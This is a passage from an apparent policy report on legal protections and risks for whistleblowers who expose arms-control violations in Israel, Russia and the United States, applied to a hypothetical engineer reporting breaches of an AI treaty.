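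Vanunu's lawyers replied that he had told the Sunday Times everything he knew in 1986 and had learned nothing since. Barnaby supported them in a sworn statement, quoted in Secrecy News' *Physicists Speak Up for Mordechai Vanunu* (2004), that Vanunu had only a technician's knowledge and that Israel would have changed its weapon designs considerably since 1985. The lawyers also suspected that the orders' real purpose was to punish him further and frighten others. After the ruling, Ilan Lerman, a former intelligence colonel, told The Washington Times (2004) that the orders were not revenge as such, but that the security services needed to "deter any further whistleblowing or betrayal".

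In another letter, written in December 2000, Vanunu said he hoped to testify about Israel's nuclear secrets to "the International Agency in Vienna", presumably the International Atomic Energy Agency. The judges cited this, along with the offer to work for spies, as evidence of the same danger. They did not consider whether an agency that inspects nuclear sites might be a more legitimate recipient than an intelligence service. They had little reason to draw that distinction, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had no duty under it to tell the agency about Dimona. A court in a country that had joined the treaty might have had to consider the difference.

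### The later rulings

The court reached the same result each time Vanunu returned. In December 2013 Feldman argued that the information was 29 years old, that no one had accused Vanunu of telling nuclear secrets to the foreigners he had met, and that he could have sent such secrets abroad remotely if he had wanted to. Bob reports in *High Court* that the state again relied on secret material, and that the judges called the restrictions preventative rather than punitive. They suggested he might do better if he obeyed the orders meticulously for some time.

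According to Amnesty International's *Vanunu case* (2014), Vanunu went back to prison in 2010 for speaking to foreigners and trying to attend Christmas Mass in Bethlehem, and spent 11 weeks in solitary confinement. In December 2019 the judges again held that he possessed dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them, but they urged the state to look for ways to ease his conditions.

The claim that Vanunu's knowledge was worthless by then is probably exaggerated, so the state's case may still have had some merit. Israel still runs the Dimona reactor, and as late as 2021 researchers were using the figures he gave in 1986 to estimate its plutonium production. A similar unpublished detail could still interest them, and perhaps a foreign government.

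The claim that he was determined to publish had become much weaker. The court admitted in 2004 that the restrictions were not very efficient and could not guarantee their purpose. Vanunu then spent 15 years under them, often breaking the rules on contact, apparently without releasing any new nuclear secret. The state could answer that surveillance had deterred him, but it could say this every year, just as it could argue every year that he still remembers what he saw. He cannot prove that he has forgotten it, and his lawyers cannot test expert evidence they are not allowed to read. Under these rules, only his death or a change of policy seems likely to end the restrictions.

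In July 2024 Vanunu wrote on Twitter that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions on him for another year and that he would post again only when he was free. The account has since disappeared. In September 2026 Hall wrote for an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons that Vanunu still could not leave Israel and was still under surveillance, but gave no date for any renewal in 2025 or 2026.

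### Why offers from abroad did not help

The day after his release, Vanunu asked Norway for asylum. Norway's immigration directorate was prepared to grant it, but the government refused, saying he had applied from outside the country. Documents that became public in 2008 showed that ministers had also refused because they did not want to act against Israel, with which Norway had friendly relations. Sweden and Ireland also turned him down because he was not on their territory.

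The rule about territory meant he could not apply until he left Israel, but Israel would not let him leave. The orders also forbade him to enter an embassy.

Norway changed its position in 2017 and offered to let Vanunu live in Oslo with his wife, Kristin Joachimsen, a Norwegian theology professor. They had married in 2015 and applied for family reunification. Israel refused to let him go. He had also petitioned Israel's Supreme Court to end his citizenship, hoping that Israel would then expel him, but the court rejected the petition in 2012.

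The legal and political obstacles in Norway were both real, but removing them achieved nothing. A visa or a promise of resettlement, meaning a move to another country with legal status and support, helps an informant only before their government stops them from leaving. Vanunu could have used one in the summer of 1986, when he was in Australia and then Britain. If draft AI agreements are to offer asylum to people like the engineer, they should let her apply in secret before she reports and should specify how she would leave the country. Requiring her government to let her leave would also help, though a government already violating the treaty's main limits might well ignore that requirement.

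### What the disclosure changed

Most specialists and the Israeli public were not surprised that Israel had the bomb. In a poll ten years earlier, 62% of Israelis were already convinced that their country had it, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). Vanunu's disclosure added photographs, a named witness and a much larger estimate of the arsenal.

That estimate has not held up entirely. The Sunday Times put plutonium production at 40 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, went back to the transcripts of his interviews and modelled the reactor on a computer. Vanunu had described a liquid that contained about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre and flowed through one unit of the plant at 20.9 litres an hour. He had also said that the plant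 shut for four months each year, which leaves 242 working days. Annual production was then

$$0.175 \times 20.9 \times 24 \times 242 \approx 21{,}200\ \text{grams},$$

or about 21 kilograms, half the published figure. The higher number matches his count of the plutonium pieces that staff made each week. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think that some of these may have contained old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons, without Vanunu knowing it.

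Vanunu seems to have reported accurately what he saw, and there is now broad agreement that his information was genuine. The error came from treating everything that passed through his part of the plant as new production. Other insider evidence can mislead in the same way. For example, an engineer who reports the electricity use of one data centre could mislead inspectors who do not know what else is running there.

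Later estimates of the arsenal are at or below the bottom of the newspaper's range. *Israeli nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2024) estimates around 90 warheads and notes that some analysts go as high as 300. A study reported by Israel National News (*Study*, 2026) also estimates about 90. Even so, the Sunday Times was much closer to these figures than earlier estimates were. The newspaper's own comparison implies that those earlier estimates were between 10 and 20 weapons.

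Israeli policy hardly changed. On the day of publication, Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region, as JTA's *Peres* (1986) reported. Israel had used this formula for years, and it still neither confirms nor denies that it has such weapons. The policy was meant to deter Israel's enemies while helping it avoid international controls. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* described growing pressure in Washington to end the policy.

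Vanunu's disclosure might have achieved more if Israel had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other parties could then have accused it of a breach, and inspectors could have cited his photographs to demand access to Machon 2. Because Israel was not a party, it could refuse inspections without breaching the treaty. A government that stayed outside an AI agreement could do the same, however good the evidence its engineers disclosed.

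## Russians who exposed chemical weapons and naval nuclear waste

In September 1992, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote in *Moscow News* that Soviet scientists had secretly developed a powerful new nerve agent. Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons. Russia had helped to negotiate the convention, whereas Israel had stayed outside the treaty that would have covered Dimona. Over the next ten years, Russian prosecutors tried Mirzayanov and two men who had written about the navy's nuclear waste. They dropped the case against Mirzayanov, lost the second case and won the third.

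### Mirzayanov and the retroactive list

Mirzayanov headed the counterintelligence department at Russia's leading centre for military chemical research. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* reports that his job included stopping the programme's chemicals from leaking into the air and waterways. David Wise, who wrote about intelligence agencies, interviewed him at length for an article that Moynihan (1994) reprinted in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*, a statement to the US Senate. Wise wrote that the new agent, Novichok, was eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal.

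The security service arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and released him after 11 days. He lost his job, and his family of four lived on small grants from human rights organisations. His closed trial began in January 1994. The Los Angeles Times reported that he soon refused to take part, calling it a Stalinist farce. The authorities jailed him again, at first with about 50 other prisoners in a 15-square-metre cell, according to Green Left's *Secret trial of Russian scientist*. On 11 March 1994 Russia's chief prosecutor dropped all charges.

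The prosecution had a serious legal weakness because chemical weapons were not on the list of state secrets when Mirzayanov published his article. Wise presumed that the government had left them off to avoid advertising that it had them. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin added them in March 1993, five months after the arrest, and made the change retroactive. But the constitution that took effect that December barred prosecutions under secret laws. Any government hiding a violation could face the same difficulty, because it could give away the violation by listing its secrets precisely in public, and a constitution like Russia's bars convictions based on a secret list.

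The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, thought Russia was breaking a treaty. He said it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity "contrary to a treaty obligation". The Independent reported in 1994 that the research would violate only pledges by Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, not international agreements. The newspaper was probably right about 1992, since states began signing the convention only in January 1993 and it took effect in 1997. By the time Pickering spoke, Russia had signed and already had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

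Mirzayanov later wrote that he and hundreds of other scientists had taken part in a "conspiracy against the future convention". He argued that the treaty's lists of chemicals omitted the Novichok agents because Russia had kept them secret. By the time he published, negotiators had already agreed on the text. An informant who comes forward while a treaty is still being negotiated could be especially useful. If the engineer in the state-run AI programme knew of a training method that the draft limits failed to cover, the negotiators could still change the text. But she could not yet say that her government was breaking the treaty, so a defence for people who report breaches might not protect her.

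### Nikitin and the missing list

Alexander Nikitin, a retired naval captain, joined the Norwegian environmental group Bellona in February 1995 to work on a report about radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet. That October the Federal Security Service (FSB) searched Bellona's Murmansk office and seized the draft. Investigators said its account of accidents on nuclear submarines contained state secrets. They arrested Nikitin in February 1996 and held him for ten months on charges of treason through espionage and disclosing state secrets.

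The outcome depended largely on dates:

- From December 1993, Article 29 of the constitution required a federal statute to define the list of state secrets.
- The State Secrets Law, passed five months earlier, listed only information that officials *could* classify.
- President Yeltsin approved a published list, Decree 1203, on 30 November 1995.
- Parliament turned the law's own list into one of information that *was* secret in an amendment of 6 October 1997.

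Nikitin had finished the work in question by September 1995, before either the decree or the amendment, so prosecutors relied instead on unpublished Defence Ministry orders. In Bellona's *Appeal to the Supreme Court lodged by prosecutor* (2000), the prosecutor argued that these orders only set degrees of secrecy, and that only their addressees needed to know them. This argument has some merit, because a detailed catalogue of military secrets would help foreign spies. But Nikitin had never been able to read one of the orders, which took effect after he had left the navy, so he could hardly have obeyed it.

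The St Petersburg City Court acquitted him on 29 December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 17 April 2000. The Supreme Court held that no valid list of secrets had existed in 1995, according to Bellona's translation of the decision, *Supreme Court verdict* (2000). The judges added that Article 64 of the old Criminal Code, which applied at the time, punished passing secrets to a foreign state but not to a foreign organisation such as Bellona. Prosecutors had charged him under Article 64's replacement, Article 275, which covered both but took effect only in January 1997.

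Even so, the case against Nikitin lasted almost five years. The FSB issued eight successive indictments, according to Amnesty International's *Supreme Court dismisses Prosecutor General's appeal against acquittal of Aleksandr Nikitin*. At the first trial, in October 1998, the judges sent the case back because the indictment was too vague for him to answer. After the final acquittal, the Prosecutor General asked the Supreme Court's Presidium to reopen the case, partly because of defects in the state's own investigation. The Presidium refused on 13 September 2000, noting that prosecutors could have corrected those defects earlier, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nikitin v. Russia* (2004) records.

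### What officials may not classify

Gauslaa (2004) reports in *Prosecution's actions arbitrary and abusive* that the City Court also acquitted Nikitin because his material concerned the environment and therefore contained no state secrets. This reflects Article 7 of the Russian Federation's Law on State Secrets (1993), which bars officials from classifying information about the environment, disasters that threaten public health, violations of human rights, or violations of the law by state bodies and their officials. Officials who do so can face criminal or disciplinary penalties, and citizens can challenge the classification in court.

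On paper, the Russian rule covers more than Germany's rule on illegal state secrets, which covers only breaches of arms control agreements and of the basic constitutional order. The Russian rule might also cover violations of an AI treaty, because Russia's constitution makes treaties part of its legal system.

Article 7 is weak because Article 5 of the same law has, since 1997, listed many military subjects as secret. A leaking submarine reactor is both an environmental danger and a military matter, and the law gives no clear rule for which article applies. Article 5 also covers scientific research of important defence or economic significance that affects the security of the state, a description that a large secret AI training run would easily fit. The Supreme Court did not mention Article 7 when it upheld Nikitin's acquittal, so his victory set no firm precedent for people who reveal unlawful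 conduct. It mainly protected people who had acted before the list existed.

### Pasko's handwritten notes

Grigory Pasko was a serving naval officer and a reporter for the Pacific Fleet's newspaper. He had filmed the fleet dumping liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan, and the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed his footage, according to Newswatch's *European court rejects complaint by Russian environmental journalist* (2009). In November 1997 customs officers seized papers from him as he left Vladivostok for Japan, and the FSB arrested him when he returned a week later.

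Prosecutors accused Grigory Pasko of gathering ten secret items for two Japanese nationals. The items included a draft article on decommissioning nuclear submarines and a list of submarine accidents. In July 1999, a military court rejected the treason charge. It convicted him of abuse of power instead and released him under an amnesty, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

Pasko's second trial ended on 25 December 2001 with a conviction for treason through espionage, based on only one of the ten items. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pasko v. Russia* (2009) describes it as handwritten notes from a meeting about naval exercises on 11 September 1997. The notes named sensitive units and described how electronic warfare units protected classified data. The trial judges rejected the experts' view that several other items were secret, partly because the list of accidents and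 a map of a military site were available in public sources, including a Greenpeace report.

Pasko had not given anyone the notes. The FSB found them in his flat, and he said they were for his own newspaper. In recorded telephone calls, a Japanese journalist who regularly paid him for information had asked about the exercises, and the court inferred from this that Pasko meant to pass the notes on. The calls were real evidence of intent, but not conclusive. Pasko had just spent a week in Japan and apparently left the notes at home, though the journalist was an accredited correspondent, so he may have had other chances to deliver them. The court sentenced him to four years, a third of the statutory minimum, and he left prison on parole in January 2003.

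The argument about secret decrees failed this time because the Supreme Court treated Pasko's conduct as a single continuing offence. He took the notes four weeks before the amended State Secrets Law came into force, but he still had them on 20 November, when it already applied. The court also cited Defence Ministry Decree 055, an unpublished order, two years after holding in Nikitin's case that unpublished rules could not support a conviction.

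The European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, that Pasko's freedom of expression had not been violated, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. It held that the State Secrets Law and the published presidential decree were clear enough together, even before the amendment. Pasko could not complain that Decree 055 was inaccessible, because he had read it in 1996 and signed a form saying so. The judges also stressed that he was a serving officer with a duty of discretion, and they called his sentence very lenient. Employees of a secret programme usually sign such forms, so the engineer would have more in common with Pasko than with Nikitin.

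Press freedom campaigners quoted by Newswatch objected that Pasko, who had exposed the fleet's pollution, was the one who went to prison. The court did not weigh the value of his reporting, because he was formally convicted of something else. Any law that protects only the report itself has this problem, because investigators who search an insider's home may well find other classified material and can prosecute the informant for that instead.

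### What foreign and scientific support achieved

Wise attributed Mirzayanov's release largely to Western pressure. Scientific and human rights organisations campaigned for him, and Moynihan singled out two individuals, Gale Colby and Irene Goldman. Their efforts probably helped, since Yeltsin's government wanted good relations with the West and the trial embarrassed it. But the charge was also legally weak, and Wise's evidence does not show how much each factor contributed. Mirzayanov later won damages from the prosecutor's office and his former institute, but a court overturned the award, The Moscow Times reported in *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*.

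Nikitin's outside help included legal planning. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights in July 1999, while his case in Russia was pending. Gauslaa, writing for Bellona, says the main aim was to prevent the courts and the FSB from sending the case back and forth indefinitely, but he credits the Russian courts with the acquittal.

Pasko had support too, including a lawyer in Oslo and Amnesty International, which recognized him as a prisoner of conscience, but he was still convicted. Foreign attention seems to have helped most when a defendant had a strong legal argument and judges were willing to hear it. Russians have since lost one place to make such arguments, because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

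### Treason law after 2012

In November 2012 parliament rewrote Article 275. The version used against Pasko covered passing secrets to a foreign state or foreign organisation, and otherwise helping them in "hostile activities" that undermined Russia's external security. The new text added international organisations, dropped the words "hostile" and "external", and specified that help could be financial, material or advisory.

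In July 2022 parliament expanded the law again with *Federal Law No. 260-FZ* (2022), which created Article 275.1, on confidential cooperation with a foreign state or a foreign or international organisation. A citizen commits this offence by establishing and maintaining a confidential relationship with one of their representatives in order to assist activity that the citizen knows is directed against Russia's security. The sentence is three to eight years, even if the citizen passes on no secrets. In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that raised the maximum sentence for treason from 20 years to life, according to Interfax's *Putin signs bill on life imprisonment for treason*.

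Scientists had also gone to prison under the older law. Igor Sutyagin, an arms control specialist who had no access to classified documents, spent 11 years in prison over work for a British consultancy. Valentin Danilov, a physicist who worked under contract for a Chinese company, received a 14-year sentence in 2004, although his supporters said the information had been declassified in 1992.

Specialists in hypersonic flight, at several times the speed of sound, have often been prosecuted in recent years. Valery Golubkin was sentenced to 12 years in June 2023. Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, from an institute in Novosibirsk, received 14 and 15 years in 2024. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered the detention of a space researcher. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) called the case the latest in a string of prosecutions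 of scientists.

These scientists were not accused of reporting violations, and secret trials make it hard to judge the evidence against them. But their cases show how risky foreign contacts have become for people with technical knowledge. The courts are also harsher than they were with Pasko. In July 2026 the journalist Daria Shipacheva was sentenced to 12 years for treason, three times Pasko's sentence (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Court Jails Journalist Daria Shipacheva 12 Years for Treason*, 2026).

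### Whether a report to a treaty body would now be treason

Reporting a violation to an international monitoring body would probably be treason under Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code if the report contained a state secret. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is an international organisation, and a body set up to monitor an AI treaty would presumably be one too. Before 2012, a defence lawyer could have argued that an organisation to which Russia belonged was not "foreign", but Article 275 no longer allows that argument.

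The article also does not seem to require a hostile purpose from someone who hands over a secret. Its phrase about activity "against the security of the Russian Federation" comes later in the sentence and most naturally applies only to other kinds of assistance. A lawyer could dispute this reading, since *Conditions for Criminal Liability for Treason*, an official Russian explainer, describes treason in general as hostile activity directed against Russia's security. The prosecutions described above do not settle the question because none involved a report to a treaty body.

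The engineer's best defence in Russia would be Article 7. If her government was breaking the law, it had no right to classify the breach, so she disclosed no state secret. The presidential list of 1995 offers a weaker argument, because one paragraph exempts from secrecy the details of troops and weapons that Russia's international obligations require it to declare openly. A similar exemption for data centres would help her only if the treaty required open declarations, and many treaties let governments make theirs in confidence.

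She could still face a charge of "other assistance", which does not depend on secrecy, even if a judge agreed that the information was not secret. The prosecution would then have to show that the treaty body was acting against Russia's security. That would be an awkward claim about an organisation Russia had joined, though less so if the government had already accused the inspectors of spying. If Russia had left the treaty, prosecutors might also use a 2023 offence of helping to enforce the decisions of international organisations to which Russia does not belong.

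Article 275.1 creates a further problem because confidentiality is part of the offence. A treaty body would normally promise to keep an informant's identity secret, and a prosecutor could use that promise as evidence of a confidential relationship. Prosecutors can also raise the charge to treason. They first accused the human rights lawyer Maria Bontsler of confidential cooperation and later of treason, for allegedly giving Ukrainian intelligence information about FSB officers. A court sentenced her to 12 years in November 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails Prominent Human Rights Lawyer 12 Years for Treason* (2026).

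She could try to leave Russia before reporting, as some Soviet biological weapons scientists did. But under Article 283.2, also added in 2022, a person with a security clearance who knowingly leaves despite a travel restriction faces up to three years in prison. Illegally taking secret documents abroad is punishable by up to four years.

The law exempts a person who has committed treason from punishment if they go to the authorities voluntarily and in time to help prevent further damage to Russia's interests, and if they have committed no other crime. For the engineer, this would probably mean telling her government what the inspectors already knew.

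## The United States Espionage Act and the official channels for complaints

Alexander Nikitin went free partly because Russia had no valid list of secrets in 1995. American prosecutors do not need such a list, because the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 when the country entered the First World War, protects information "relating to the national defense", which can include documents that were never stamped as classified. But the United States also has a legal procedure for taking complaints that involve secret information to Congress, and none of the Russian defendants had a similar option.

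### What prosecutors must prove

No single American statute forbids every disclosure of a state secret. In *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, a guide for members of Congress, Mulligan and Elsea (2023) describe a patchwork of statutes under which the charge depends on the information, the recipient and the defendant's state of mind.

The Espionage Act does not define national defence. In 1941 the Supreme Court read the phrase to cover the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". Later courts added that the government must have guarded the information closely, and that its release must be at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government. Juries decide whether information meets these tests, but classification is strong evidence that it does, and judges rarely question the government's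 claim of damage. Information about a secret AI training run with military uses would very probably meet them.

Prosecutors bring most leak cases under section 793, headed *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Subsection (d) applies to people with lawful access to national defence material. The government must prove that the defendant willfully gave such material to someone "not entitled to receive it". If the material was information rather than a document or other object, the government must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or benefit "any foreign nation". Subsection (e) covers people without lawful access in nearly the same terms. Each offence carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

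Someone who speaks from memory therefore has slightly more protection than someone who hands over a memo. This difference does little to protect a person reporting a treaty violation, because the treaty's other parties gain an advantage as soon as they learn of the breach, and the report is usually meant to help them respond. In 2006 one federal judge required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government, but later judges have not followed that ruling.

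Section 794 covers what American courts call classic spying. It prohibits giving defence information, or attempting to give it, "directly or indirectly", to a foreign government or its representatives, employees or citizens. The defendant must have intended, or had reason to believe, that the information would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. The Supreme Court has read this as requiring bad faith. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, except in narrower circumstances where a court can impose death, for example if the disclosure directly concerned nuclear weapons or another "major weapons system or major element of defense strategy".

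Section 798 protects information about codes and the interception of communications, but only if the government has classified it. The maximum sentence is again ten years. Mulligan and Elsea say the disclosure must also harm the United States or benefit a foreign government at U.S. expense. The U.S. Code is less clear, and a prosecutor could argue that this condition applies only to "using" the information, not to passing it on. The engineer in the state-run AI programme could face this charge if her project trained models to break foreign codes.

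The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. This information is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. Under *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, a person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe that the data would have that effect, the maximum is ten years. Under a separate provision, staff and contractors who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person face a fine of up to $12,500 but no prison term. Congress thus distinguished an insider's breach of duty from an attempt to help another state, though prosecutors could still charge the same disclosure under section 793. AI has no equivalent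 of Restricted Data, so these rules would reach the engineer only if her model were used for nuclear weapons work.

### Why a good motive is no defence

In July 1984 Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, took satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk. He cut off the borders that carried the secrecy markings and mailed the pictures to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in London. The magazine's publisher had paid him for other work, and he wanted a job there. Morison said he had hoped to show the public how serious the Soviet threat was and build support for a larger defence budget.

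The trial judge excluded testimony about Morison's patriotism. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Morison* (1985), the judge held that a person can disclose information "willfully" without a bad motive. On appeal, Morison argued that Congress had aimed section 793 only at spies. Judge Donald Russell (1988), in *United States of America v. Samuel Loring Morison*, replied that Congress had written a separate section for spies, with heavier penalties, and that the two sections differ in who receives the material. Section 793 covers disclosure to anyone not entitled to the material, including a magazine. The court also held that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect Morison. He received a two-year sentence, and President Bill Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

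Morison's case was a poor test of a whistleblower's defence because he exposed no wrongdoing by his own government and stood to gain from the leak. But judges have applied the same rule to people with stronger claims to that defence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021) notes that courts excluded evidence of motive in the cases of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Daniel Hale, who leaked documents about drone strikes.

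There are serious reasons for this rule. An employee usually sees only part of a programme and may not know what harm a disclosure will do, and almost any defendant could claim a public purpose afterwards. These are good reasons to make a public-interest defence hard to win, but weaker reasons to keep the evidence from the jury altogether, especially where the secret concerns something the government had no right to do.

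The five best-known cases ended very differently:

| Person | Disclosure | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | Pentagon study of the Vietnam War, to newspapers | Section 793, conspiracy, converting government property | Mistrial in 1973; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Thomas Drake | Alleged mismanagement at the National Security Agency (NSA), to the *Baltimore Sun* | Ten felonies, five under the Espionage Act | Guilty plea to one misdemeanour; a year's probation and 240 hours of community service |
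| Chelsea Manning | Diplomatic cables and military files, to WikiLeaks | Aiding the enemy; Espionage Act offences under military law | Acquitted of aiding the enemy; 35 years on other charges, which President Obama cut short in 2017 |
| Reality Winner | NSA report on Russian election hacking, to *The Intercept* | Section 793(e) | Guilty plea; 63 months |
| Daniel Hale | Drone warfare documents, to a reporter | Espionage Act offences | Guilty plea; 45 months |

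Ellsberg and Drake avoided prison for reasons other than the value of their disclosures. The court dismissed the charges against Ellsberg after learning of undisclosed wiretaps and a government-ordered burglary at his psychiatrist's office. Much of the material in Drake's case turned out to be unclassified or already public. Mulligan and Elsea found that, as of 2023, nobody had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure.

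Motive can still affect the sentence. In Hale's case, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the judge to weigh the harm against the importance of the information to public debate. Hale's lawyers asked for 12 to 18 months, and he received 45, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*. The judge told him he "could have been a whistleblower" without leaking documents. The Dissenter's *Daniel Hale Receives 45-Month Sentence For Releasing Drone Documents* objected that Hale would almost certainly have been prosecuted for describing their contents. Section 793 supports that objection because it covers information as well as documents.

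### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors still use these laws. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who had worked for the CIA. Prosecutors accuse him of giving classified reports to a journalist with whom he was in a relationship. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators say they identified him by comparing five of the journalist's articles with five classified reports, then checking who had opened them. At most six people had visited her publication's web page from the government building where he worked. Investigators say that only Brinksman had opened all five reports and all five articles.

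The case has not been tried, but the method would work well against the engineer. Only a small team would know about an undeclared training run, and its computers would probably record who read what. A newspaper could promise to protect her name and still publish a detail that identified her.

The charges against James Comey, a former FBI director, show that an informant whom one administration does not prosecute may still face charges from the next. Espionage Act charges like these must be filed within ten years. Prosecutors filed two counts on 5 October 2026, exactly ten years after someone else allegedly passed defence information to a *New York Times* reporter. Comey's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They say that two earlier investigations had found no reason to prosecute, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*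 (2026).

Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for disloyal employees, tried to share classified information with a foreign government. The FBI arrested him in May 2025 after he left material at an agreed location. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the FBI had set up the drop to intercept the material and that Laatsch was allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting defence information to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). None of these prosecutions concerned a report of a treaty violation.

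### From the inspector general to Congress

Intelligence employees and contractors can lawfully take classified complaints to Congress under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They do so through an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. Despite its name, the original act did not protect them against reprisals.

The complaint must raise an "urgent concern". This means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It also includes lying to Congress about such an activity, wilfully withholding important facts about it, or punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. Disagreements about public policy do not count. The procedure then runs as follows:

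1. The employee submits the complaint to the agency's inspector general, or to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and, if so, sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence.
3. That official has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, with any comments.
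4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, and then follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

The fourth step prevents an inspector general from suppressing a complaint. But it also means that the agency head learns who is about to complain to Congress and has some control over how they do it.

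Protection against reprisals came later, in October 2012, when President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbade intelligence agencies to dismiss or demote staff, or revoke their security clearances, in retaliation for lawful reports. An employee who suffered a reprisal could ask an inspector general to review it, and then request a further review by a panel of three inspectors general. Congress wrote the main protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, fled with NSA documents.

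These protections are weaker than those most American employees have. The executive branch handles most enforcement, so an intelligence officer generally cannot sue over a reprisal as a worker in private industry could. Courts are also very reluctant to review decisions about security clearances, and an engineer without a clearance cannot do classified work.

### How a complaint can stall

A complaint in 2019 exposed a weakness in the procedure. On 12 August, an intelligence officer complained that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival, Joe Biden. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

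Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that it was not an urgent concern. The statute at the time covered intelligence activities under the director's authority, and the lawyers said that a president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not such an activity. Atkinson disagreed, and on 9 September he told the committees that a complaint existed without revealing its contents. After a subpoena and growing public pressure, the committees received it on 25 September. That was 44 days after the officer submitted it, and the statute allows 21.

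The Justice Department had a reasonable argument about the text, since the director supervises intelligence agencies and has no authority over the president's diplomacy. But its interpretation left the officer without a guaranteed route to Congress for a complaint that an inspector general considered serious. It also let lawyers who answered to the president settle a question about the president's conduct.

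The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and he dismissed Atkinson two months later. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including those for the departments of Defense, State and Energy. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

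The offices stayed open under acting heads and could still receive complaints. But the president, who may have ordered the violation, can replace the official who would rule on the engineer's complaint.

### The case for using the channel anyway

The official channel is still much safer than a leak. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, lawfully told the Senate Intelligence Committee of his concerns about an operation that used a Russian scientist to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran. A jury later convicted him of disclosing the operation to a *New York Times* reporter, and he received 42 months in prison.

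The channel can also produce better decisions. An inspector general can examine documents that the informant never saw and may discover that the government had confidentially declared the activity to its treaty partners. Congress can summon officials and cut off funding without revealing to foreign intelligence services how a programme works. The 2019 complaint reached Congress partly because the statute required Atkinson to act on it.

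These advantages depend on someone in the chain wanting to stop the violation. If the president and the leaders of both committees had all approved the secret data centre, an employee could follow every step of the complaint process correctly and change nothing. Thomas Drake had cooperated with an inspector general's inquiry into NSA programmes, but prosecutors still charged him over his contacts with the *Baltimore Sun*.

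### What AI whistleblower laws add

Legislators have written AI whistleblower laws mainly for employees of private companies. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing protection for these employees is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which forbids employers to punish workers who report a violation of law to the government or inside the company. A federal statute also protects people from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation. An engineer at a contractor could need both protections, but neither permits her to disclose defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it.

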